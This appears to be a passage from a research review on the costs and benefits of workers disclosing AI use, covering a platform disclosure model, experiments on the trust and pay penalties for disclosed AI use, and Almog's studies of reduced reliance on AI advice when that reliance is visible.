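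### A model of the choice

If clients can't infer AI use from silence, someone has to penalize workers for hiding it. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (January 2026), Wu, Zhang and Mehra worked out when a content platform such as YouTube would want to do that. Each creator in their model makes one piece of content, by hand or with AI. Under a disclosure rule, a creator who uses AI must label the content or risk getting caught. The table defines the symbols and gives their values in a worked example.

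| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of revenue that the platform keeps | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of making the content by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost with AI, as a fraction of c | 0.2 |
| v | Quality of AI content, where handmade content has quality 1 | 1 |
| f | Fraction of its value that AI content keeps once viewers know AI made it | 0.5 or 0.3 |
| β | Probability that the platform's detector classifies content correctly | 0.6 |
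| k | Further fraction of value that remains when viewers learn that the creator hid the AI use | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty for hiding AI use, if caught | 0 or 0.5 |

A creator's revenue rises with the value viewers place on her content. If she works by hand, she earns 1 − r − c, which is her share of the revenue from content of quality 1 minus the cost of making it. If she uses AI and discloses it, she earns (1 − r)fv − δc, because her costs fall to δc but every viewer discounts the content's value v by the factor f. If she hides AI use, she earns (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc. With probability β the detector catches her, viewers apply a second discount k as well as f, and she pays the penalty p. Otherwise viewers value the content in full.

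Suppose a creator's viewers value content half as much when they know AI made it (f = 0.5). If she makes the content by hand, she earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.20. If she discloses AI use, she earns 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.25. If she hides it and there is no penalty, viewers value the content at 0.4 when the detector catches her and 1 when it doesn't, or 0.64 on average. She then earns 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 ≈ 0.35, so hiding is her best choice. The next table adds a penalty of 0.5 and a second creator whose viewers dislike AI more.

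| | f = 0.5, no penalty | f = 0.5, penalty 0.5 | f = 0.3, no penalty | f = 0.3, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AI, disclosed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AI, hidden | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Best choice | Hide | Disclose | Hide | Work by hand |

The same penalty leads the first creator to disclose her AI use and the second to stop using AI. The second creator's AI content is as good as her handmade content and costs a fifth as much to make, but her viewers would discount it too heavily if they knew it was made with AI.

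Wu and colleagues assume that f is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. In the example, when there is no penalty, creators with f below 0.06 work by hand, those between 0.06 and 0.77 hide their AI use, and those above 0.77 disclose it. This last group discloses voluntarily because they would lose little from a label and more if viewers caught them hiding. A penalty of about 0.30 is enough to stop all hiding. Creators with f below 0.43 then work by hand and the rest disclose. Raising the penalty further changes nothing because no one is still hiding AI use. The penalty needed depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. It would be about 0.38 if the detector were right 55% of the time. If the detector were right 90% of the time, creators would have no reason to hide even without a penalty.

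In Wu and colleagues' model, a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit and always increases transparency, defined as one minus the probability that AI content appears without a label. In the example, replacing a policy of only labeling the AI content the platform detects with a disclosure rule lowers creators' total profit from 0.39 to 0.31 and raises the platform's profit from 0.22 to 0.25. The platform takes a share of revenue but pays none of the production costs, so it gains when creators whose viewers dislike AI go back to working by hand, while those creators bear the extra cost.

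The platform gains from a rule only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both intermediate. With the other values as in the example, the rule raises the platform's profit when v is between about 0.43 and 1.30. Below that range nobody uses AI, so there is nothing to disclose. Above it, AI content is so good that the labels lose the platform more revenue than they protect. If v is 1.2, the rule raises profit only when making content with AI costs about 9% to 72% as much as making it by hand.

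The best penalty under a rule eventually falls to zero as AI improves, but it can rise first. In the example it rises from 0.30 at v = 1 to about 0.50 at v = 1.3, because better AI makes hiding more tempting. It stays there until v reaches about 1.5 and then drops to zero, because the platform would rather have good AI content unlabelled than lose the revenue. By then the platform would already earn more with no rule. A platform that quietly stops enforcing its labels may therefore be responding to better AI, even if viewers want the labels as much as before.

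### Does the model fit employees and clients?

Wu and colleagues assume that the detector sometimes flags handmade content but that its creator can always clear her name through a free appeal. This removes the problem that stops silence from unravelling, which is that workers can't prove they didn't use AI. Suppose the creator with f = 0.5 works by hand and has no appeal, and viewers and the platform treat her as a hidden AI user whenever the detector is wrong, which is 40% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, her expected payoff drops from 0.20 to −0.11, and she would do better to use AI and disclose it. Without a way to prove they didn't use AI, honest people can be driven by a harsh penalty to stop working by hand.

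The model describes creators who own their output and keep whatever time AI saves them. An employee may keep that time only if her manager doesn't know about it. In the example, AI saves the creator 0.40 of cost whether or not she discloses. If she is instead an employee, her manager may respond to disclosure by filling the freed hours with more work at the same pay. Once the manager has taken back more than an eighth of the saving, she does better working by hand than disclosing. With the penalty of 0.5 still in place, she stops using AI. A rule that leads creators to label AI work on a platform could therefore lead office workers to use AI less, unless their employer lets them keep enough of the saving.

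In the model, the detector catches good and bad content equally often, but at work mistakes often expose people, as when Deloitte cited a book that didn't exist. A worker who checks AI output carefully is therefore much safer than one who doesn't. One scientist in the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues studied checked every reference from AI, because it invented quotations about half the time and expert reviewers would notice. Fear of exposure made this scientist more careful, which helps readers, but a careful worker still has little reason to disclose.

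The model leaves out clients who are harmed by not knowing that AI was used. In it, a viewer who never learns that AI made a video values it in full, so being misled doesn't harm him. That assumption may be reasonable for entertainment, but not for legal analysis. In the example, the rule lowers the combined profit of platform and creators from about 0.61 to 0.57 per piece of content. If hidden AI use harms the average viewer by more than about 0.04, the rule is worth having overall, even though the creators lose. The platform has no reason to count this harm unless viewers leave.

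### When the employer can't see the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can rely less on AI when an evaluator may see how much she relies on it. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) is a hidden-action model in which a manager decides whether to let a worker build an AI "twin" that does her tasks. How much the worker invests in the twin depends on how easily she can edit its output and on whether the manager can judge that output without her. A manager who can't judge it still needs her, so she probably has less to fear from teaching the twin her job.

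Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, studied what happens when workers use AI that firms struggle to restrict or monitor. In their model, firms cannot observe workers' effort, and AI makes all work easier but helps more with adequate work than with excellent work.

Here is a made-up example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a careful worker always produces a report worth $1,200, while a careless one does so half the time and otherwise produces a worthless one. The effort of being careful costs the worker the equivalent of $400, and being careless costs her $100. The firm pays $600 for a good report and nothing for a bad one. She nets $200 on average either way, so the payment is just enough to make her careful, and the firm earns $600.

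Now AI cuts the cost of careful work to $380 and of careless work to $20. At the old pay, careful work nets her $220 and careless work $280, so she works carelessly. She is better off than before, but the firm's average profit falls to $300. The firm would have to raise the payment to $720 to make her careful again, which would leave it $480. It can earn more by giving up on care. If her best alternative is worth $50, the firm can offer a narrow job at a flat $70 and earn $530 on average. Although AI made every kind of work easier, she ends up with $50 instead of the original $200, and the firm with $530 instead of $600.

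The outcome depends on what she could earn elsewhere. If her best alternative were worth $300, the firm would keep the careful job and raise her payment from $700 to $720. Fahn and colleagues conclude that better alternatives, including unemployment benefits, help preserve good jobs.

In this model, a worker gains from using AI quietly as long as her pay and duties stay fixed, even if the firm knows about AI in general. But the firm can redesign the job without catching anyone if it expects that everyone in the role now has a chatbot. A worker who never used one would have her job changed too, and she would find it hard to prove that she deserved to keep the old one.

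## Do people trust and pay workers less when AI use is disclosed?

In most experiments so far, people who learned that a worker had used AI trusted the worker less, thought less of their ability or paid them less, even when the work was the same. The effect is much smaller for some tasks than for others, and a few studies found none. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging strangers.

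### Trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In one, students judged a professor who had graded a test. Some were told that the professor had used AI, some that the professor had used a human teaching assistant, and some nothing about help (Glessmer, 2025, reading notes on the paper). Students trusted the professor least when they were told about the AI. Their trust dropped by 16%, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. The professor delegated the grading in both the AI and the assistant versions, so the students seem to have objected to AI and not just to delegation.

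In another experiment, investors who judged a firm by its advertisement trusted the firm 18% less when the advertisement disclosed AI use. This was close to the 16% drop in students' trust in a professor, although here an organisation made the disclosure rather than an individual. Clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use. These percentages compare average ratings, so a 16% drop does not mean that one in six students stopped trusting the professor.

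The effect was in the same direction for routine emails, job application letters and tax refund estimates, and among students, legal analysts and hiring managers, according to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the two researchers' own account for the Mexican business school EGADE. Participants who used AI often were no more forgiving than the rest.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a grade to reflect a teacher's judgement. A teacher who discloses grading with AI draws attention to a departure from that expectation, while one who uses AI silently still appears to meet it. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three perceptions. In their example, a human resources manager tells her team that she shortlisted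 candidates with ChatGPT. Her colleagues may think that this is not how hiring is normally done (typicality), that she is avoiding the work (commitment) and that the shortlist does not reflect her own judgement (authenticity). People raised all three concerns in written interviews, and in a later experiment disclosure lowered trust and all three perceptions. The researchers also argue that the perceptions fall in that order, but this claim rests on a statistical model of participants' answers and is less certain than the fall in trust.

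Careful wording did not prevent the loss of trust when Schilke and Reimann tested it. Trust fell even with statements that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. EU publishers therefore have a reason to use the review exemption in Article 50, since they will probably keep some trust by leaving the label off.

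Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure lowers it by an assumed 30%. She then loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, and for a single logo it is probably far lower. But the risk accumulates. If each job carries a 5% chance of exposure and she does two jobs a month for the same client, she has about a 71% chance of being exposed at least once within a year. Silence is therefore riskier in a long relationship, where trust also matters most, than in one-off work.

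### Ability and effort

Doubts about a worker's ability or diligence can damage a career more than a general loss of trust. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their hypotheses and methods in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first, in which 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent, and they were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

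Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. As in the grading experiment, help from a person did not have the same effect. So the workers were right to worry that using AI would hurt their image, though the two experiments don't establish whether workers overestimate the penalty.

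Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran a similar test in the spring of 2026 on 961 full-time US knowledge workers. Everyone read the same email summarising a business proposal, supposedly from the same colleague. Only a short note about how the colleague had done the work varied. Atlassian found that participants who saw an AI disclosure were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project. The company's headline figure is that they rated the colleague "10x lazier". That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it could describe a rise from 1% to 10% of participants or from 8% to 80%.

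The colleague's stated motive changed the ratings somewhat. When the note said AI had "saved me time", 45% rated the colleague's effort well and 43% would recommend them. These figures rose to 56% and 51% when it said AI had helped to support the team and client. Both versions got much lower ratings than saying nothing about AI. Schilke and Reimann's gentler wordings also did worse than not mentioning AI, although Atlassian's result suggests that wording can reduce the loss.

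Atlassian concludes that companies should celebrate AI use, which is clearly in its interest as a software company. Participants rated their own team's attitude to AI on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among those in celebrating teams, the laziness penalty nearly disappeared, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than a colleague who didn't mention AI. This evidence is weaker than Atlassian's evidence for the penalty because the company did not assign participants to teams. Atlassian acknowledges that celebrating cultures are concentrated in technology companies and similar workplaces, where staff may have liked AI before their teams celebrated it.

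*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people give less help to colleagues who work with AI because they see those colleagues as dependent on it. A new employee who discloses AI use could therefore get less advice as well as lose some standing.

### Pay

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found in 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people consistently paid less to workers who had used AI. The result held across tasks, types of worker and forms of payment, regardless of what participants thought of the output's quality. It held both in hypothetical scenarios and when participants set real payments for gig workers. The 2025 version of the research, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues), reached the same conclusion from 11 studies with 3,846 participants.

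Two perceptions explain the pay cuts. People think AI users put in less effort and have less agency, which Kim and colleagues define as the degree to which a person is the originating source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Workers can put in the same effort but have different amounts of agency. Suppose two copywriters each spend three hours on a campaign. One invents the slogan and has AI adapt it for twelve formats. The other has AI invent the slogan and adapts it by hand. The first has far more agency. Workers who kept creative control of the main task recovered most of the lost pay, so the first copywriter should lose less pay than the second, even though both used AI.

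Clients often can't tell how a copywriter used AI. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that when a disclosure lacks detail, managers seem to assume that AI use reduced the worker's agency. Some coding assistants automatically add a line naming themselves as co-author, without showing which parts a person wrote. Software developers are working on more informative labels. The coding platform OpenHands marks each line that AI wrote, and an IBM toolkit produces a statement of what the chatbot generated and what a person checked.

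More detail doesn't always help the discloser. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested 40 news readers with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and only the detailed one lowered trust. The sample was small, and news readers differ from managers deciding a particular worker's pay. The two findings could both be right if detail helps when it shows that a person did the important part, and hurts when it lengthens the list of what AI did.

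Kim and colleagues also found that people cut pay less when the employment contract made cuts impermissible. Suppose a client pays a designer $400 for a logo plus a bonus of up to $100 at the client's discretion. On learning that AI helped, the client can reduce the bonus to $40 without breaching the contract. If the contract instead fixes $500 for an accepted logo, paying $440 is a breach, and most people won't do that even if they think the designer deserves less credit. The Writers Guild agreement protects screenwriters' pay in the same way. Once a contract ends, though, the client may offer $440 for the next logo. For salaried staff, the penalty probably shows up in reviews and promotions, which contracts rarely fix. Freelancers and gig workers have the most to lose from disclosure because their pay depends more on tips, bonuses and repeat offers.

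Niszczota and Grützner measured how much people would pay to penalize workers for using AI. Each participant had 40p, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p of a worker's £1 bonus. They gained nothing from doing so. All the workers had perfect scores, and the AI's answers were always correct. Participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI on all five tasks, more than three times as much as for workers who had no access to AI, and the amount rose steadily with use. At high levels of use, they destroyed more when they saw actual use than when a worker reported it, so admitting to AI use seems to have reduced the penalty somewhat.

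The setting probably made the penalty large. Counting emojis has no value except as effort, so a worker who clicks a button for the answer has done almost nothing to earn the bonus. Clients who buy a market study, by contrast, want the study itself. Each participant also made 13 decisions in a row about workers who differed only in their use of AI, which must have made AI use hard to ignore.

### Prejudice or reasonable inference?

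Employers should try to change these judgements if they are prejudiced, but if they are reasonable, disclosure gives people information they can use. Researchers usually test for prejudice by holding the work constant. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

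A manager can reasonably rate a worker lower for using AI, even when the work is identical. Suppose half of a firm's analysts are strong. Without AI, 80% of the strong analysts and 20% of the weak ones would write a memo as good as the one on the manager's desk, so she can be 80% confident that the writer is strong. With AI, 90% of the strong analysts and 70% of the weak ones would, so her confidence should fall to about 56% if she learns that the writer used it. This reasoning supports a lower opinion of the writer but not paying less for the memo, which is worth the same to the firm either way.

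If the manager in this example believes that most analysts use AI, she should discount a memo with no disclosure almost as much as one that discloses AI use. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, 94% had used AI at work, so people in such jobs should assume that an unlabelled email may well have involved it. Yet participants in Atlassian's main study treated the silent colleague far better than the one who disclosed. Part of the gap therefore looks like a reaction to the mention of AI, beyond anything participants could sensibly have learned from it.

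A hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues also counts against the idea that people judge AI users purely by inferring how well they will perform. The researchers collected 801 people's results on a visual task and their reported use of AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never used it, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an early summary of the research, reports that managers who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. Managers who often used AI tended to prefer the daily users. Both groups had the same information and the same reason to choose well, so at least one group let its own habits guide the choice.

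Paying people to predict workers' accuracy doesn't remove the penalty either. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, participants ranked 20 real people by how many answers each would get right in a second job, and they earned more for better predictions. Each profile showed the person's accuracy and AI use in the first job. Participants still marked down heavier AI users, even though others had judged them for their own AI use earlier in the experiment. They either expected heavy users to do worse or disliked heavy use enough to risk some of their pay.

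Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. This may not be simple prejudice. A person can catch errors that the software would let through, but people are not always good at catching them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two would have alone. Someone who knew that might reasonably prefer the system without the user.

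The best defence of the penalty is that AI work can take up the recipient's time. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to check, correct or redo it. The sender saves time by shifting work to a colleague. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received workslop and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, about 2% of a full-time job. The estimate depends on recipients recognising AI work, which they do badly, so some of what they blamed on AI may have been careless human writing.

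The extra time needed to check AI-assisted work can justify a lower price. Suppose a client normally checks a report in half an hour, but needs an hour and a half if AI helped write it, because invented references are hard to spot. If her time is worth $100 an hour, paying $100 less makes up for the extra hour. In a test with identical code or emails, this reason applies only if participants imagine the errors they would have to look for in other work. Kim and colleagues found lower pay whatever participants thought of the output's quality, so checking time can't be the whole explanation.

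A recipient who can't tell careful AI users from careless ones will probably apply the average discount to both. Careful users who disclose then lose trust because of other people's errors, while careless users who stay silent lose none unless somebody exposes them. Anyone can write "I checked every reference", which may be why Schilke and Reimann found that a claim of human review did not restore trust. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore looked beyond disclosure and asked 1,534 Microsoft employees what colleagues owe one another when they prepare AI-supported work, share it and take responsibility for it. Alessio Artuffo, who runs the learning platform Docebo, argues in The Next Web's report that what matters is whether the person behind the work can defend and fix it. A manager can test that with a few questions about the memo, and would learn more from the answers than from a label.

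### Where disclosure costs little or helps

The penalty depends heavily on the task. Reif and colleagues asked 1,006 people to assess candidates for manual jobs, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI saw AI users as lazier and as a worse fit, above all for the manual work. Dolan reports that the penalty disappeared for the digital work, where AI users seemed slightly better suited than people who used ordinary office software. The result fits the legitimacy explanation, because using AI for a task that clearly suits it breaks fewer expectations.

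Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, also found that people criticised using AI to write code or organise schedules far less than using it for social tasks. People would probably judge a manager more harshly for drafting a condolence note with a chatbot than for planning the holiday rota with one. Acar and colleagues still found a penalty for using AI to write code, so technical work offers only partial protection.

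In at least one experiment, disclosure raised trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed machine-learning research summaries to 69 readers who knew the field. People wrote some of the summaries, AI edited others, and AI generated the rest from the full paper. In half of the design, readers learned how each summary was produced, and in the other half they had to guess. The informed readers gave higher ratings for trust and quality. Those who had to guess could not reliably identify AI's involvement, but their suspicions still affected their ratings. All 69 had used AI systems, so they may have been unusually tolerant.

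These studies compared disclosure with different alternatives. In Atlassian's experiment, the alternative was silence, and nothing prompted participants to think about AI. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, it was an explicit question about whether AI was involved, which invites suspicion. Disclosure may therefore help when the audience is already wondering whether AI was used. A consultant whose client has just read about Deloitte's invented references might lose less trust by explaining how she used AI than by waiting for the client to ask.

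According to the review in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), one advertising study found that disclosure could have a positive or negative effect. The experiments in that review all used American, Dutch or British participants. The penalty for disclosure could be larger or smaller in countries where people think differently about effort or technology.

### Who pays more, and is the penalty fading?

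The evidence conflicts on whether some workers are penalized more than others for using AI. Acar and colleagues found that reviewers marked down women and older engineers more severely than others for the same code. Reif and colleagues described employees with 384 combinations of age, gender and occupation and found no difference in the penalty. Reif had expected the penalty to depend on career stage, but it did not.

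A third result is closer to Reif's. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) showed 1,030 people fictional advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The doctor's demographics made little difference. Because the comparison group said they never used AI, some of the gap may come from participants favoring doctors who avoid it.

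Engineering may be different. Acar and colleagues' reviewers worked in a field with few women, where a reviewer who already doubted a woman's skill could treat her AI use as confirmation. People who read about an unnamed office worker or a family doctor may have fewer such doubts. If that is right, requiring everyone to disclose would harm some engineers more than others for the same conduct. An employer could check for this by comparing the reviews of men and women who disclose.

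There is also little evidence that the penalty is fading. Reif and colleagues found that frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy, so the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity and frequent use had no such effect. In their experiments, favourable attitudes to technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it. The two teams measured different things, and a person may stop thinking of AI users as lazy but still find AI-assisted grading improper.

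Younger people don't seem more tolerant either, since the penalty in the family doctor study was stronger among younger participants. Atlassian still found a large penalty in the spring of 2026, when almost everyone it surveyed used AI. To test whether the penalty is shrinking, researchers would need to run the same experiment on similar people in different years. Atlassian's email study and Schilke and Reimann's grading experiment can't show a trend because they used different tasks, participants and questions. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

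### What judgements of strangers cannot show

Most participants in these studies judged someone from a few lines of text, or in the paid experiments from a score and a number. Reif points out that these were first impressions, so the evaluators could not weigh AI use against a long reputation for hard work. She thinks the penalty may be weaker between people who know each other. A manager who has watched an analyst catch errors for five years learns little about her diligence from one note about ChatGPT.

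Knowing the worker doesn't always help, however. The Next Web retells the case of Aubrey, who spent more than a year speeding up a costly medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present the project to senior leaders as if Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had done it, then told the room that she had built it in a minute with AI. Her annual review was lukewarm, and her boss admitted that the moment had counted against her. Deepak, an IT developer in India, began crediting the coding agents he used and thinks it stalled his promotion, because his managers came to assume that the software had done all his good work. These are the workers' own accounts, and we can't know what would have happened without the disclosures. But both describe harm to a review or promotion, which a single survey rating does not capture.

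An invented colleague's work also has no consequences. In a real office, a manager can see whether a proposal wins the client and revise her opinion of the person who sent it. That could remove the penalty for someone whose AI-assisted work keeps succeeding, or the software could still get the credit, as Deepak describes.

Experiments also assign disclosure at random, while real workers choose whether to disclose. Those who expect to lose little, such as people with an established reputation or in teams that like AI, are probably the most likely to do so. A company that compared workers who disclose their AI use with those who don't might therefore find no penalty, even if the silent workers would be penalized for disclosing.

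## Do workers use AI differently when others can see it?

Staying silent often doesn't protect a worker who fears the AI penalty, because many AI tools keep a log that her employer can read. She can still change how much she uses AI. In two experiments by David Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, people followed good AI advice less often when someone could see them doing it, and they made more mistakes as a result. Where employers reward visible AI use, workers use AI more, but some of the extra use is padding.

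### The Upwork experiment

Almog describes the larger experiment in the March 2026 version of *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, under the company name BuildingAI, for a half-hour job sorting images. All had done similar work before. The job paid $10, and BuildingAI would invite 30% back for the same kind of task at $20. An HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, would score each worker, and a higher score improved the odds of an invitation. After Almog explained the research, one worker withdrew their data, leaving 449.

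Each worker saw 50 blurred images and chose a label for each from 16 options, such as cat, chair or truck. She then saw the AI's label. If the two differed, she could keep her own or switch to the AI's, but she couldn't pick a third. Almog correctly told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time. He measured AI reliance as the share of all images on which a worker switched.

The three groups differed only in what the HR specialist would know, and each worker read the arrangement for her own group. For the first group, the specialist would see only the percentage of correct final answers. For the second, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed her answer after seeing the AI's. The third group had the same arrangement as the second, but BuildingAI also told these workers it had assured the specialist that it had carefully screened all candidates and that they had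 a solid record on Upwork.

All three groups knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate on the same AI-assisted task, so workers who wanted the second job had no stated reason to avoid the AI.

| What the HR specialist saw | AI reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy and AI reliance | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy and AI reliance, after reassurance about workers' records | 25.9% | 76.5% |

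Across the two visible groups, reliance fell to 26.2% and accuracy to 76.4%. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. Over 50 images, a worker whose reliance was visible switched about two fewer times and got one or two more answers wrong. When the worker and the AI disagreed, the switching rate fell from 64% to 56%.

Workers were giving up advice that was better than their own judgement. None of them beat the AI unaided, and they would have scored about 85% by copying it every time, more than the average in any group. About 25% of workers beat that score by combining their own judgement with the AI's when their reliance on it was private, compared with 18.5% when it was visible.

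Greater care doesn't seem to explain why the visible groups relied on AI less. They spent about two seconds, or 10%, longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the visible groups were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog checked this by cancelling 14% of the first group's switches at random. That cut the accuracy the first group gained from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible groups' gain of 20.3.

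The reassurance made no detectable difference, although Almog had expected it to reduce the effect, much as a long acquaintance might. In a later questionnaire, workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they had tried to meet by using less AI. The specialist had still never met the workers, so the result doesn't tell us much about people who know each other well.

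### What the workers were afraid of

The experiments on strangers in the previous section suggest that observers see AI users as lazy, but Almog's workers worried more about something else. After the image task, he told them that BuildingAI would leave feedback on their Upwork profiles, where future employers could read it, and let each worker choose one of three sentences to include. The sentences described her as a hard worker, as highly skilled, or as confident in her own judgement.

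In the group whose reliance on the AI was private, 57% chose a sentence about their effort, 31% one about their skill and 12% one about confidence in their own judgement. Almog told the visible groups that their feedback would also state whether they had used the AI more or less than average. He reminded them that heavy reliance might concern future employers, and that the sentence they chose could help to offset this. In these groups, 26% chose confidence.

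The reminder may have prompted some of that shift by telling workers that they had something to offset. But it didn't mention judgement, and workers could have responded by choosing effort or skill, but they chose both less often. Effort was still the most common choice, at 49%. When Almog later asked 283 of the workers how important each trait was to show employers, they ranked confidence last for work in general and first for work involving AI.

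About 30% of the visible groups asked Almog to leave the statement about AI use out of their feedback. He had promised to drop it for everyone if anyone objected, so it never appeared. The university's ethics committee had worried that the statement could harm the workers.

The fear was realistic, at least as far as other workers were concerned. The evaluators in the previous section, who marked down heavier AI users even when paid to predict accuracy, were returning workers from Almog's visible groups. On average, one extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point out of 100, and one extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three adopted recommendations therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Less reliance was enough to rank some profiles above others that were ten points more accurate. When Almog analysed the 93 evaluators individually,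 reliance clearly affected the scores given by 70 of them, and 69 of those 70 marked it down.

Almog uses a simple model to show how such a penalty changes a worker's choices. The worker switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own falls below a cut-off. If nobody sees her reliance on the AI, the best cut-off is κ, the probability that the AI is right. If evaluators penalise reliance, the best cut-off drops to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.36, the penalty that the returning workers applied, the cut-off falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a blurred shape is a cat, and the AI calls it a dog. Switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, but the penalty is equivalent to 36 points, so she keeps her answer.

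By this measure, the workers would have done better to behave as if no one could see their AI use. The visible groups gave up 2.7 points of accuracy to lower their reliance by 4.3 points. If the HR specialist had scored them as their peers did, they would have gained about 1.5 points for the lower reliance and lost 2.7 for the lower accuracy. Perhaps they expected the specialist to be harsher than their peers, or disliked looking dependent on a machine regardless of how it affected their score.

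### When no money depends on the impression

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people hold back from using AI even when the observer's opinion can't affect their pay. He had 220 US residents, paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, do the same image task. They earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone then had to join a one- to two-minute video call to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the person on the call would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare this with the average.

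The person on the call was Almog, reading from a script. The participants didn't know him, couldn't get more work from him and could earn the bonus only by being right. Even so, those who expected the review followed the AI on 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog estimates that the advice they rejected was right 85% of the time, while the answers they gave instead were right about 25% of the time.

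Forty-two of the 110 people who expected the review said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect it. Those who expected the review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI, so at least some of them seem to have known they were holding back. Some may also have guessed that a researcher who measures AI use disapproves of it, although the instructions were neutral. Almog regards such reactions as part of what he was measuring, since employees guess at their bosses' opinions too.

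Only non-white participants reacted to the review in this experiment, and Almog presents this finding as exploratory. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and found no difference by ethnicity, gender, education or experience on the platform, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

### Would a written disclosure have the same effect?

Almog tested automatic visibility, with software counting the switches. Workers could not edit or omit the count, so they could look less reliant on AI only by relying on it less. A consultant who must write "drafted with AI" on a report could instead use AI and omit the sentence. A disclosure rule that depends on her honesty might therefore make her less truthful without changing her AI use. Almog's results can't show whether she would use AI less or hide that she used it.

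A label also carries less information than a percentage. A worker who cuts her reliance on AI from 30% to 26% looks slightly better to someone who sees the percentage. If her report must carry the same label either way, she gains nothing by using AI a little less. She might stop using it altogether or carry on as before.

Image sorting also makes relying on AI look worse in one respect. Each worker who switched had given her own answer and then abandoned it because the AI's was different, so it isn't surprising that she worried about seeming unsure of her judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot for a first draft hasn't abandoned an answer of her own, and is probably more worried about seeming lazy or unoriginal, like the people Reif and colleagues surveyed.

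Accuracy fell when workers followed the AI less because it was right 85% of the time and the workers, unaided, were right 55% of the time. On a task where AI often invents sources, a lawyer who relies on it less because a partner can see her usage might produce better work. The fall in reliance is therefore more likely to carry over to other jobs than the fall in accuracy.

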